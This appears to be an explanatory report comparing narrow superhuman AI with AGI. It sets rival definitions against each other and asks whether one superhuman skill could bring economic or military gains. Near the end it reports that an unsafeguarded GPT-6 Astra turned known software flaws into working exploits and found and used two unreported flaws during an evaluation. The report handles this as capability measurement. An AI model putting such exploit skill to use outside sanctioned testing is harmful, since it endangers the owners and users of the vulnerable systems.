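# Narrow superhuman AI and artificial general intelligence: how they differ, and whether narrow capability is enough for military or economic gains

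## The terms and the two questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do each one. Narrow AI is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* points out that claims about AGI are hard to verify because no universally accepted test for it exists.

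A system is superhuman when it does better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions. Several narrow systems already meet this definition. People still dispute whether such narrow skill is enough to win a war or make a country richer, or whether gains on that scale require a system with the breadth of human ability.

### A chess engine, a protein model and a language model

Stockfish is a free chess program that only searches for good moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that it was rated 3652 in April 2026 on a list that ranks chess programs against one another. Only differences between ratings matter. A player who is d points ahead can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is about 91 percent for a lead of 400 and 97 percent for a lead of 600. Programs and people mostly play in separate pools, so Stockfish's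 rating isn't directly comparable to a grandmaster's. But programs have long been much stronger than people, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the Go program AlphaGo as superhuman in a single domain. The comparison with humans is looser than in chess, because no biologist predicts protein shapes by eye at a level worth measuring. The practical alternative to AlphaFold is slow laboratory work.

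GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a large language model, meaning that it learns from vast amounts of text and produces text, code and commands. It is also general-purpose, because people can use it for many tasks without retraining it, whether or not it counts as AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. It reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. These are the company's own figures, and a high percentage does not establish superhuman skill unless humans have taken the same test.

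Scores also depend on the harness, the software that sets a model's memory, tools and number of attempts in a test. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model in the world'* includes this caveat about Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar problems. For example, a language model that plays chess like an amateur on its own would play at a superhuman level if the harness let it run the chess engine Stockfish.

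Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human directing or approving each step. It differs from generality. Stockfish is narrow but picks every move of a game alone, while a very broad language model may do nothing until a person types a request, and that person may then check every line of the answer. Some writers use autonomy to distinguish tool AI, which assists a human who decides, from agent AI, which carries out tasks itself. One model can be both. Astra works as a tool when it drafts a summary for someone to edit, and as an agent when it installs and tests software by itself.

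### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud worried mainly about arms races in self-replicating machinery, and he saw advanced AI as another route to the same danger. He defined advanced AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He cared whether such a machine could take a person's place, not whether it would be conscious.

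Gubrud contrasted artificial general intelligence with ordinary information technology, which multiplies what engineers and commanders can do but doesn't replace them. He argued that people limit both industrial production and military operations because they tire, they make mistakes, and some of them resist being sent to senseless wars. A general replacement for the brain would remove that limit in both areas, so the term was tied to the economic and military questions from the start.

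The phrase spread only after other people came up with it again. Around 2002 two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that his working title was "Real AI", which he thought too edgy because narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, who founded a company to build AGI, gave Morhardt a slightly different account in an interview for Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel still objects to the existing label "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for a system like Deep Blue.

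The new term was meant as a contrast to narrow AI. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that the vast majority of the field built programs for one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. They wanted software that could solve varied problems across domains and also control itself, so they included autonomy in the definition, which Gubrud had not done explicitly. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it divided her colleagues into serious and frivolous researchers. She adds that some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as research on games, later advanced the whole field.

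Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their link to the physical world once it became obvious how badly machines handle objects. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a working definition that covers only non-physical work. It defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of such work at an expert level, including projects that last months. A system could meet this definition and manage Gubrud's mine but still need people or other machines to do the digging.

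### Two things called "narrow"

Writers use "narrow" to describe both a system that can do only one thing and a single superhuman skill in a system that can do many other things. Treating these as the same causes much confusion.

Deep Blue and Watson were single-purpose systems. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) observed in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue's skill at chess was useless for any other problem without substantial human reprogramming. Adapting Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to insurance or call-centre support would have required engineers to rewrite much of it and people to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

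Astra does not fit that description. A general-purpose model that finds software flaws better than any human but does some office tasks badly is not a narrow system, even though its superhuman skill is narrow. Its abilities are uneven, superhuman on some tasks and subhuman on others, and many writers call this profile "jagged".

This is now the usual case because developers put many skills into one model. OpenAI claims that Astra is state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and computer use, and a system that sets a new record in one of these fields can now usually work in the others too. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives.

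Benchmark scores are limited evidence of how uneven these models are. Engadget lists a score of 57.7 percent for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, next to its perfect score on ExploitBench, but one test may simply be harder than the other. Chess is better evidence because all players are rated on the same scale. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically for chess. That model and several others played 32 games each against eight engines of varying strength. Over seven rounds of training, the chess model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697. It finished more than 600 points above Sol, from the OpenAI family that preceded Astra, and more than 450 above Google's Gemini, gaps that predict winning rates of 97.4 and 94.6 percent. The chess model still ranked below Leela, a dedicated engine. On this evidence, frontier general-purpose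 models are far from superhuman at chess, the game in which narrow AI won its most famous victory.

The two senses of "narrow" also differ in what a skill can lead to. Wang and Goertzel report in *Introduction* that most AGI researchers in 2012 believed general intelligence could not be achieved by bundling special-purpose systems together. That belief concerned programs like Stockfish, which can only play chess. A general-purpose model can combine a superhuman skill with its ability to read documentation, write code and follow a plan. Chess engines have changed very little outside chess, but it would be rash to expect the same of a model that is superhuman at breaking into computers.

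### What "enough" means

Whether one superhuman skill suffices depends on what it has to suffice for, and both the economic and the military side have degrees.

Private profit is the least demanding degree of economic gain. Superhuman skill does not guarantee it (the superhuman chess engine Stockfish is free), and profit need not make anyone else better off. A trading program can earn its owner a fortune by beating slower traders to a price, while leaving the country about as rich as before. Higher productivity in one sector is a more demanding degree. Economists often measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. A software industry raises its TFP if it ships more useful programs with the same staff and computers.

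Faster growth of the whole economy is much harder to get. If a sector that makes 2 percent of national output doubles its production with unchanged inputs, the economy gains about 2 percent, once. Growth that stays faster needs gains that keep coming or spread widely, and weak links hinder this. A weak link is an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output. For example, if a product needs an hour of design and an hour of assembly, making design instantaneous and free doubles output per worker. Making the design software a thousand times better after that doesn't raise output further, because assembly still takes an hour.

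Real production is usually less rigid than that. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of two, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of an input leads firms to use about 2 percent more of it relative to the other. If the elasticity between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and even an unlimited supply of one cannot raise output above a limit set by the others. Genewein and colleagues expect a similar limit if many cognitive tasks still need humans. Those tasks would become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them would rise.

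Some people have defined AGI by economic results. METR records two such definitions, $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world output. These are very far apart, because world output exceeds $100 trillion a year. A company could make $100 billion in profits, less than a thousandth of that output, with little effect on world growth.

The smallest military success is winning a single engagement, such as an air battle or an intrusion into an enemy network. A lasting edge means continuing to win after the opponent has adapted, copied the system or found a way around it. A decisive strategic advantage, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

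Success at one of these degrees is weak evidence about the next. In the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies crushed an Iraqi army that was outnumbered and a generation behind in technology. Gubrud wrote that this result gave no clue to how the same arsenal would fare against an equal. He granted that a country far enough ahead in molecular manufacturing, his main subject, might be able to disarm every rival. But he thought any country was unlikely to get such a lead, because nuclear weapons would still deter, leaders would lose their nerve, and other countries would be hurrying to catch up. This is a judgement about how states behave, and he made it long before anyone had a system like Astra to reason from.

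A finding about economic gains doesn't settle whether there are military gains, or vice versa. A skill might bring its owner large profits but no military advantage, or win battles that cost more than they return. This report therefore states the degree to which each later conclusion applies.

### Why a forecaster needs both answers

Public argument often confuses two questions: which systems count as AGI, and what one superhuman skill can achieve. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Singh, *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*). By some definitions he may be right. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, so people have to choose where to draw the line. But whether Brockman is right does not determine whether economies will grow faster or the balance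 of military power will shift.

Defining AGI by its economic effect makes the problem worse. If AGI means 10 percent world growth, then "AGI will bring rapid growth" is true by definition, and a forecast of AGI's arrival is just a growth forecast.

A forecaster can keep the questions apart with a line of arithmetic. For any effect, such as a decisive strategic advantage or a doubling of the growth rate, by a given date:

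P(effect) = P(AGI) × P(effect | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(effect | no AGI)

The definition of AGI determines what the first factor in each product refers to. The last factor, the probability of the effect without AGI, depends largely on how powerful a single superhuman skill is. People who assume that nothing much happens before AGI are in effect setting this factor to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance of AGI by the date, an 80 percent chance of the effect if AGI comes, and a 20 percent chance of the effect if it does not. The total probability of the effect is then 38 percent, or 24 percent if the last factor is set to zero. Someone who then adopts an easier definition of AGI, which Astra already meets, has to raise the probability of AGI and revise both conditional probabilities, but the total should stay at 38 percent because only the label has changed.

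## How definitions separate AGI from superhuman skill in one domain

Researchers who define AGI agree that a chess engine such as Stockfish doesn't qualify, but they disagree about what it lacks. Depending on the definition, AGI requires competence at a wide range of tasks, the ordinary mental abilities of an adult, usefulness in paid work, the ability to learn, or some combination of these with the freedom to act unsupervised. The choice of definition matters for systems whose abilities lie between those of a chess engine and those of a person.

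The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers could probably devise a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. Suppose a company builds 500 such systems, each for a different task, and adds a program that routes each request to the right one. Each system is superhuman at its own task, but none learns anything after delivery, and the bundle rejects any request that matches none of the 500 tasks. Whether the bundle counts as AGI or as 500 narrow systems depends on the definition.

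### Performance and generality

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who can write English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

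"Levels of AGI" classifies a system as narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
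| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A model that is superhuman at 40 tasks out of 100 and no better than an unskilled person at the other 60 is therefore only Emerging AGI, the lowest level. Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of September 2023 this rating because they found them Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The researchers think Competent AGI best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

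A bundle of narrow systems joined by a routing program is still narrow AI, a category that already covers a "set of tasks". It falls short of AGI because it can't learn a new skill, and because the test that Morris and colleagues propose is a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They point out that a tester can show that a system isn't AGI at a given level simply by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, which would take a few minutes for the bundle. The routing program itself doesn't disqualify the bundle, because Morris and colleagues insist that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it.

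But the table has only two columns, while the range of tasks a system can do varies by degree. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 70 percent of cognitive tasks. It is Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues decline to set the figure. They expect it to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. A tester could avoid the problem by dropping the columns and reporting the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level. Stockfish would then have a tiny share at the superhuman level and none at the other levels. But calculating these shares requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues leave to a future benchmark.

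### Cognitive breadth

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says an AGI must match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It lists ten areas of ability, each worth 10 points out of 100. The areas are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistics on how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together.

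| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A system's score is 10 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀), where aᵢ is the fraction of area i that it has mastered. No fraction can exceed one, so superhuman skill in an area adds no more to the total than full mastery does. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, an area that runs from arithmetic to calculus, so a successor that proves research-level theorems gains nothing there. Stockfish, which can't read a question, recognise a picture or remember a story, would score about zero, as would AlphaFold.

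Even with the cap, a system can score high overall while scoring zero in one area. A system with full marks everywhere except long-term memory storage would score 90, which looks close to AGI, but it might forget each day's work overnight. It still wouldn't count as AGI, because that requires a score of 100.

The equal weights are open to challenge. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the paper, calls some of its decisions, including how much weight each measure gets, "fairly arbitrary". By simple arithmetic, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51 if memory storage counted for 20 points and the other areas shrank in proportion, and would rise to 63 if vision, hearing and speed were dropped. Changing the weights changes how close a system seems to AGI, but no choice of weights would make GPT-5 an AGI as long as memory storage counts for something.

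The bundle is harder to score because the result depends on which 500 tasks the company picked. A collection of factory inspection tools and trading programs would do badly. But the company could have built its systems to match the psychologists' tests, with one to recall short lists of digits, one to caption photographs, and one to infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback. Narrow AI is good at well-scoped tasks like these, so such a bundle could score very high.

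Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. They also want to measure underlying abilities, not tricks that compensate for missing ones. But psychologists' tests work on people partly because human abilities are correlated. Someone who recalls lists well in a clinic will probably recall a shopping list too, so a small sample of tests supports conclusions about many other abilities. The scores in the bundle are independent of each other, so a perfect result on list recall is no evidence about anything the company didn't build.

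The paper describes its target as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and says that the score doesn't directly predict automation. A score of 100 therefore wouldn't show whether a system would make a country richer.

### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The $100 billion profit threshold mentioned earlier is cruder. Marcus's *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering it. Aguirre gives the figure as revenue, which would be much easier to reach because a company can sell $100 billion of services and still lose money.

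Defining AGI by a profit threshold classifies companies rather than machines. Marcus observes that Apple's iPhone would have met this standard long ago. The bundle of 500 systems would qualify once it earned its owner enough, even if one trading program brought in all the money and the other 499 sat idle.

The charter's wording is more serious, and Marcus has a better objection to it. He imagines companies replacing every job, one at a time, each with its own domain-specific system. He says this would be impressive but would leave out what the word "general" is supposed to mean. The bundle is a small version of his example. Suppose each of its 500 systems does one task, and a typical job consists of 20 tasks. The bundle can then do 25 complete jobs, which is far less than most paid work. If each system instead does a whole job, and those 500 jobs account for 60 percent of the value of all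 work, the bundle meets the charter's definition as long as it runs without supervision. Stockfish and AlphaFold don't come close to meeting it, since each does one step in a very small part of the economy.

Marcus is right about the word, but his objection also supports the case for narrow AI. If separate narrow systems could take over most paid work, the economy could change enormously without general intelligence. The harder problem for the bundle is that new products and rules create tasks no system was trained for, so a bundle that covers most paid work this year covers less of it next year unless somebody keeps adding systems.

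Morris and colleagues point out that a law or a union agreement might keep a capable system out of a job, so a definition that counts work actually done can underrate the system. They prefer to count what a system could do. They also doubt that economic value covers everything people mean by intelligence, since some artistic and emotional abilities have no clear price.

### Learning ability

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns limited experience into new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for how unfamiliar the tasks are and discounts ability that came from built-in knowledge or long practice. If two programs reach the same standard at a board game new to both, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, a test of skill rates them equally, but Chollet rates the one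 that needed 20 games far higher.

By this standard Stockfish and AlphaFold have almost no intelligence, whatever their results, because neither can pick up a new skill. The bundle has none either, despite its 500 skills. The company that built it does learn, because its engineers collect data and train a 501st system when customers want something new. If the routing program did that work itself, and did it quickly, the bundle would do well on Chollet's measure even though every part was still narrow. If the routing program were a general-purpose language model that wrote code and called specialists when it needed them, the bundle would contain one general part, the router.

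In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet about learning but want to drop the word "general". They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

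Goldfeder and colleagues start from the claim that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, yet an ordinary program on a modern computer beats him easily, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. People seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems. Both sides could be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn without limits, while they are talking about what one learns in a lifetime.

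Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialists partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. They add that a model with limited capacity can perform worse when it learns unrelated tasks together, and they cite AlphaFold as a system that succeeded by concentrating on one problem. But the theorem doesn't fully support their case, because its average includes problems that nobody wants a machine to solve, with no pattern that would let past examples help predict the next one. Useful tasks share a lot of structure, such as language and arithmetic, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help.

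Their evidence about peak performance is stronger. The chess-trained language model described earlier still ranked below Leela, a dedicated engine. But a general model can call the best chess engine instead of competing with it.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence is also a demanding target, even though its proponents reject generality. It requires a system to outperform every human at every task humans can do, which goes well beyond the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues. The definition also includes tasks humans cannot do, but only those with "utility", which it leaves undefined. Two laboratories with different ideas of what is useful could therefore measure the same system and disagree about how adaptable it is.

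### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre separates three properties that other definitions tend to mix: autonomy, generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He calls a system full AGI if it has all three at or above the level of top human experts. He thinks this combination would allow machines to replace people wholesale.

Stockfish has competence and autonomy but no breadth. AlphaFold also lacks breadth, and it has little autonomy because it returns a predicted structure and a scientist decides what to do next. The bundle handles more tasks but still isn't adaptable. Its autonomy depends on whether the company lets it act by itself or makes it wait for someone to approve each answer.

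Aguirre also describes a narrow system as one that can surprise people with its results but not with the kind of thing it does. A top chess program makes moves no human could predict, but it only plays chess. GPT-4's developers, by contrast, found abilities in it that they hadn't intended. By this test the bundle is still narrow, since anyone can read its list of 500 tasks and know what it will attempt.

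Suppose a machine matched top experts at every cognitive task but only answered questions, with people checking every line. Morris and colleagues would call it AGI, because they treat autonomy as a separate choice that designers make once a system is capable enough. Aguirre would not call it full AGI, because it lacks autonomy, one of his three required properties. He also requires much more intelligence than Hendrycks and colleagues do. He concedes that no human has the intelligence he requires of full AGI, and compares it to that of a large group of top experts combined. A machine that equalled one well-educated adult in all ten cognitive areas would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but at most weak or partial AGI for Aguirre.

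| Definition | Stockfish | AlphaFold | The bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, Morris and colleagues | Superhuman narrow AI | Superhuman narrow AI | Superhuman narrow AI |
| Ten areas, Hendrycks and colleagues | About 0 | About 0 | Near 0 or very high, depending on the 500 tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Not AGI | AGI if it does most paid work unsupervised |
| $100 billion in profits | Not AGI | Not AGI | AGI if it earns enough |
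| Chollet's learning efficiency | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none, unless it can train new parts |
| Adaptability, Goldfeder and colleagues | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless it can train new parts |
| Three properties, Aguirre | Narrow | Narrow | Broad but fixed, so not full AGI |

People disagree about whether a bundle of narrow systems is AGI mostly because some of these definitions count the skills a system already has, while others count its ability to learn new ones. A company can meet the first kind of definition by adding enough narrow systems. That doesn't work for the second kind, because having more existing skills doesn't help a system with an unfamiliar task.

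### Whoever picks the tasks decides the verdict

Whether real systems count as AGI also depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the levels of Morris and colleagues, the ten cognitive areas or Chollet's learning measure. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The exercise is an illustration, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. Its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't apply to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

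Aguilera Briones also argues that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can move share prices, trigger regulation and change what governments buy. A definition makes a poor public standard if the company that wrote it profits from a particular answer, though that doesn't make the definition false.

Angshul Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the worry into mathematics. Majumdar writes AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is the distribution that sets how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computing, memory, time and tools. A system must meet nine conditions. The breadth condition is

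P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ.

The system must reach the pass mark θ on all but a small share δ of tasks drawn at the frequencies in μ. Majumdar argues that every version of AGI depends on μ, because a system passes if every task drawn is one it does well and fails if every task is one it does badly. Calling a system AGI therefore has no definite meaning unless the tasks are stated, and Majumdar concludes that forecasts of AGI's arrival that don't state them are meaningless too.

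The central point is correct, although the proof is loose. It relies on distributions that contain a single task and assumes that doing this task well meets all nine conditions. One condition requires that practice on earlier tasks improve results on new ones, which good performance on a single task doesn't guarantee.

Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy AGI status, but the proof works only when the change is larger than δ, the share of failures already allowed. Suppose the definition tolerates 5 percent failures and a system fails on 2 percent. The failure rate can't rise by more than the distribution shifts, so the system still meets the breadth requirement after any shift below three percentage points. Only a system already at the limit can lose AGI status through an arbitrarily small shift.

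The best reply to the sceptical claim is that a definition of AGI doesn't have to hold for every conceivable distribution of tasks. No person would count as generally intelligent if an opponent could choose a test made up entirely of that person's worst task. Majumdar's own results allow for definitions that specify a limited class of distributions, and within a sensible class the verdict on whether a system is AGI can be very stable.

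For example, suppose a list has 1,000 equally common tasks, and critics can make any task up to twice as common or as little as half as common. A system that fails at 20 of the tasks has a failure rate of 2 percent, which the critics can raise to at most 4 percent. If the definition allows 5 percent failure, the system passes whatever frequencies they choose. Stockfish, which does one task, can reach a success rate of at most 0.2 percent. The bundle, if all its 500 tasks are on the list, can score anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. It always fails if the definition requires 95 percent, but if a bare majority is enough, the result depends on who sets the frequencies. So the dependence on tasks is a serious problem for classifying systems in the middle, but it hardly matters for telling a chess engine from a system with human breadth.

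The bundle fails Majumdar's transfer condition no matter how often each task comes up, because it never learns from use and so practice can't improve its results on new tasks. Majumdar included that condition to rule out a "bag of independent skills".

Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can answer such questions about the behaviour of all programs. By the same theorem, no program can decide for every other program whether it always plays legal chess moves, yet people trust Stockfish to play legal moves because they have tested it for years. The result rules out a universal certifier but does not affect ordinary testing of a particular system.

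Someone still has to write the list of tasks, since no theorem can supply it, but testers can control when they write it and who sees it. If a company knows the list in advance, it can build a bundle of narrow skills to match and claim a high score for generality. Independent testers can guard against this by writing new tasks after the company has frozen its system. A bundle of fixed skills will then fail on tasks it wasn't built for, while a system that can learn might succeed.

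## What tests show about the strongest current systems

GPT-6 Astra falls in the middle range where the choice of definition of AGI matters most. It can do far more than a chess engine and can work out some tasks it has never seen. When OpenAI launched it on September 3, 2026, well-informed people looked at the same scores and disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, because they used different definitions and disagreed about what the scores measured.

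### The dispute over Astra

Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch but was vague about what he meant. Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In an interview described by Diario TI (2026), Brockman emphasized how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt. That is closer to Chollet's definition than to the one in OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work. Business Standard points out that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

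Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. Within hours Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus's first reaction to the model, Astra, was that it looked "pretty impressive" and seemed to be a genuine advance, according to a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. But he thinks it falls below conventional definitions of AGI because progress in areas such as programming doesn't establish general ability, Expansión reports.

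Forrester, a research firm, agreed with Huang's conclusion and supplied the criteria he had left out. Its analysts call Astra an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, they concede that its learning lasts only for one session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Forrester also accuses Marcus of changing his standard. He co-wrote the definition with ten cognitive areas, but he judged Astra by ten requirements from a bet, some of which sound more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair, but Astra would fail the ten-area definition too, because it forgets everything after each session.

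ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

The argument has continued with newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition.

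### Astra's scores

| Test | What the model must do | Astra's score | Human comparison | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with definite answers | 97.6% | None reported | Choosing a worthwhile problem |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Median player among those who finished each level | Chance events, open-ended goals |
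| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer desktop | 72.6%, with partial credit | None reported | Anything that needs the internet |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer experts' exam questions, with tools allowed | 57.2% | None reported | Long projects |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 100% | None reported | Finding the flaws |

OpenAI published these figures, except the 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which came from ARC Prize. Astra doesn't lead on every test. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2, a score reported by Anthropic itself.

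Astra's 72.6 percent on OSWorld doesn't show how many tasks it finished, because the score includes partial credit. A model that does 70 percent of the steps in every task gets the same score as one that finishes seven tasks out of ten and fails the rest completely. An office could use the second model, but with the first, staff would have to fix the work on every task.

Nothing in the table shows superhuman skill in the strict sense of beating the best human. Only ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, which ARC Prize drew from about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra's new mathematics is better evidence because it can be compared with the best published results. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to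 186. In November, *AI #196*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reported a much larger result, a proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about primes unsolved since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. If it stands, at least one general-purpose model has done mathematics that every human had failed to do.

Computer security is the other area where Astra may be superhuman. A version without the safeguards OpenAI puts on the public product got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that test used known flaws, so information about them may have been in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that the training data covered the older flaws,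 or just that the newer ones were harder to exploit. During this test Astra also found and used two unreported flaws.

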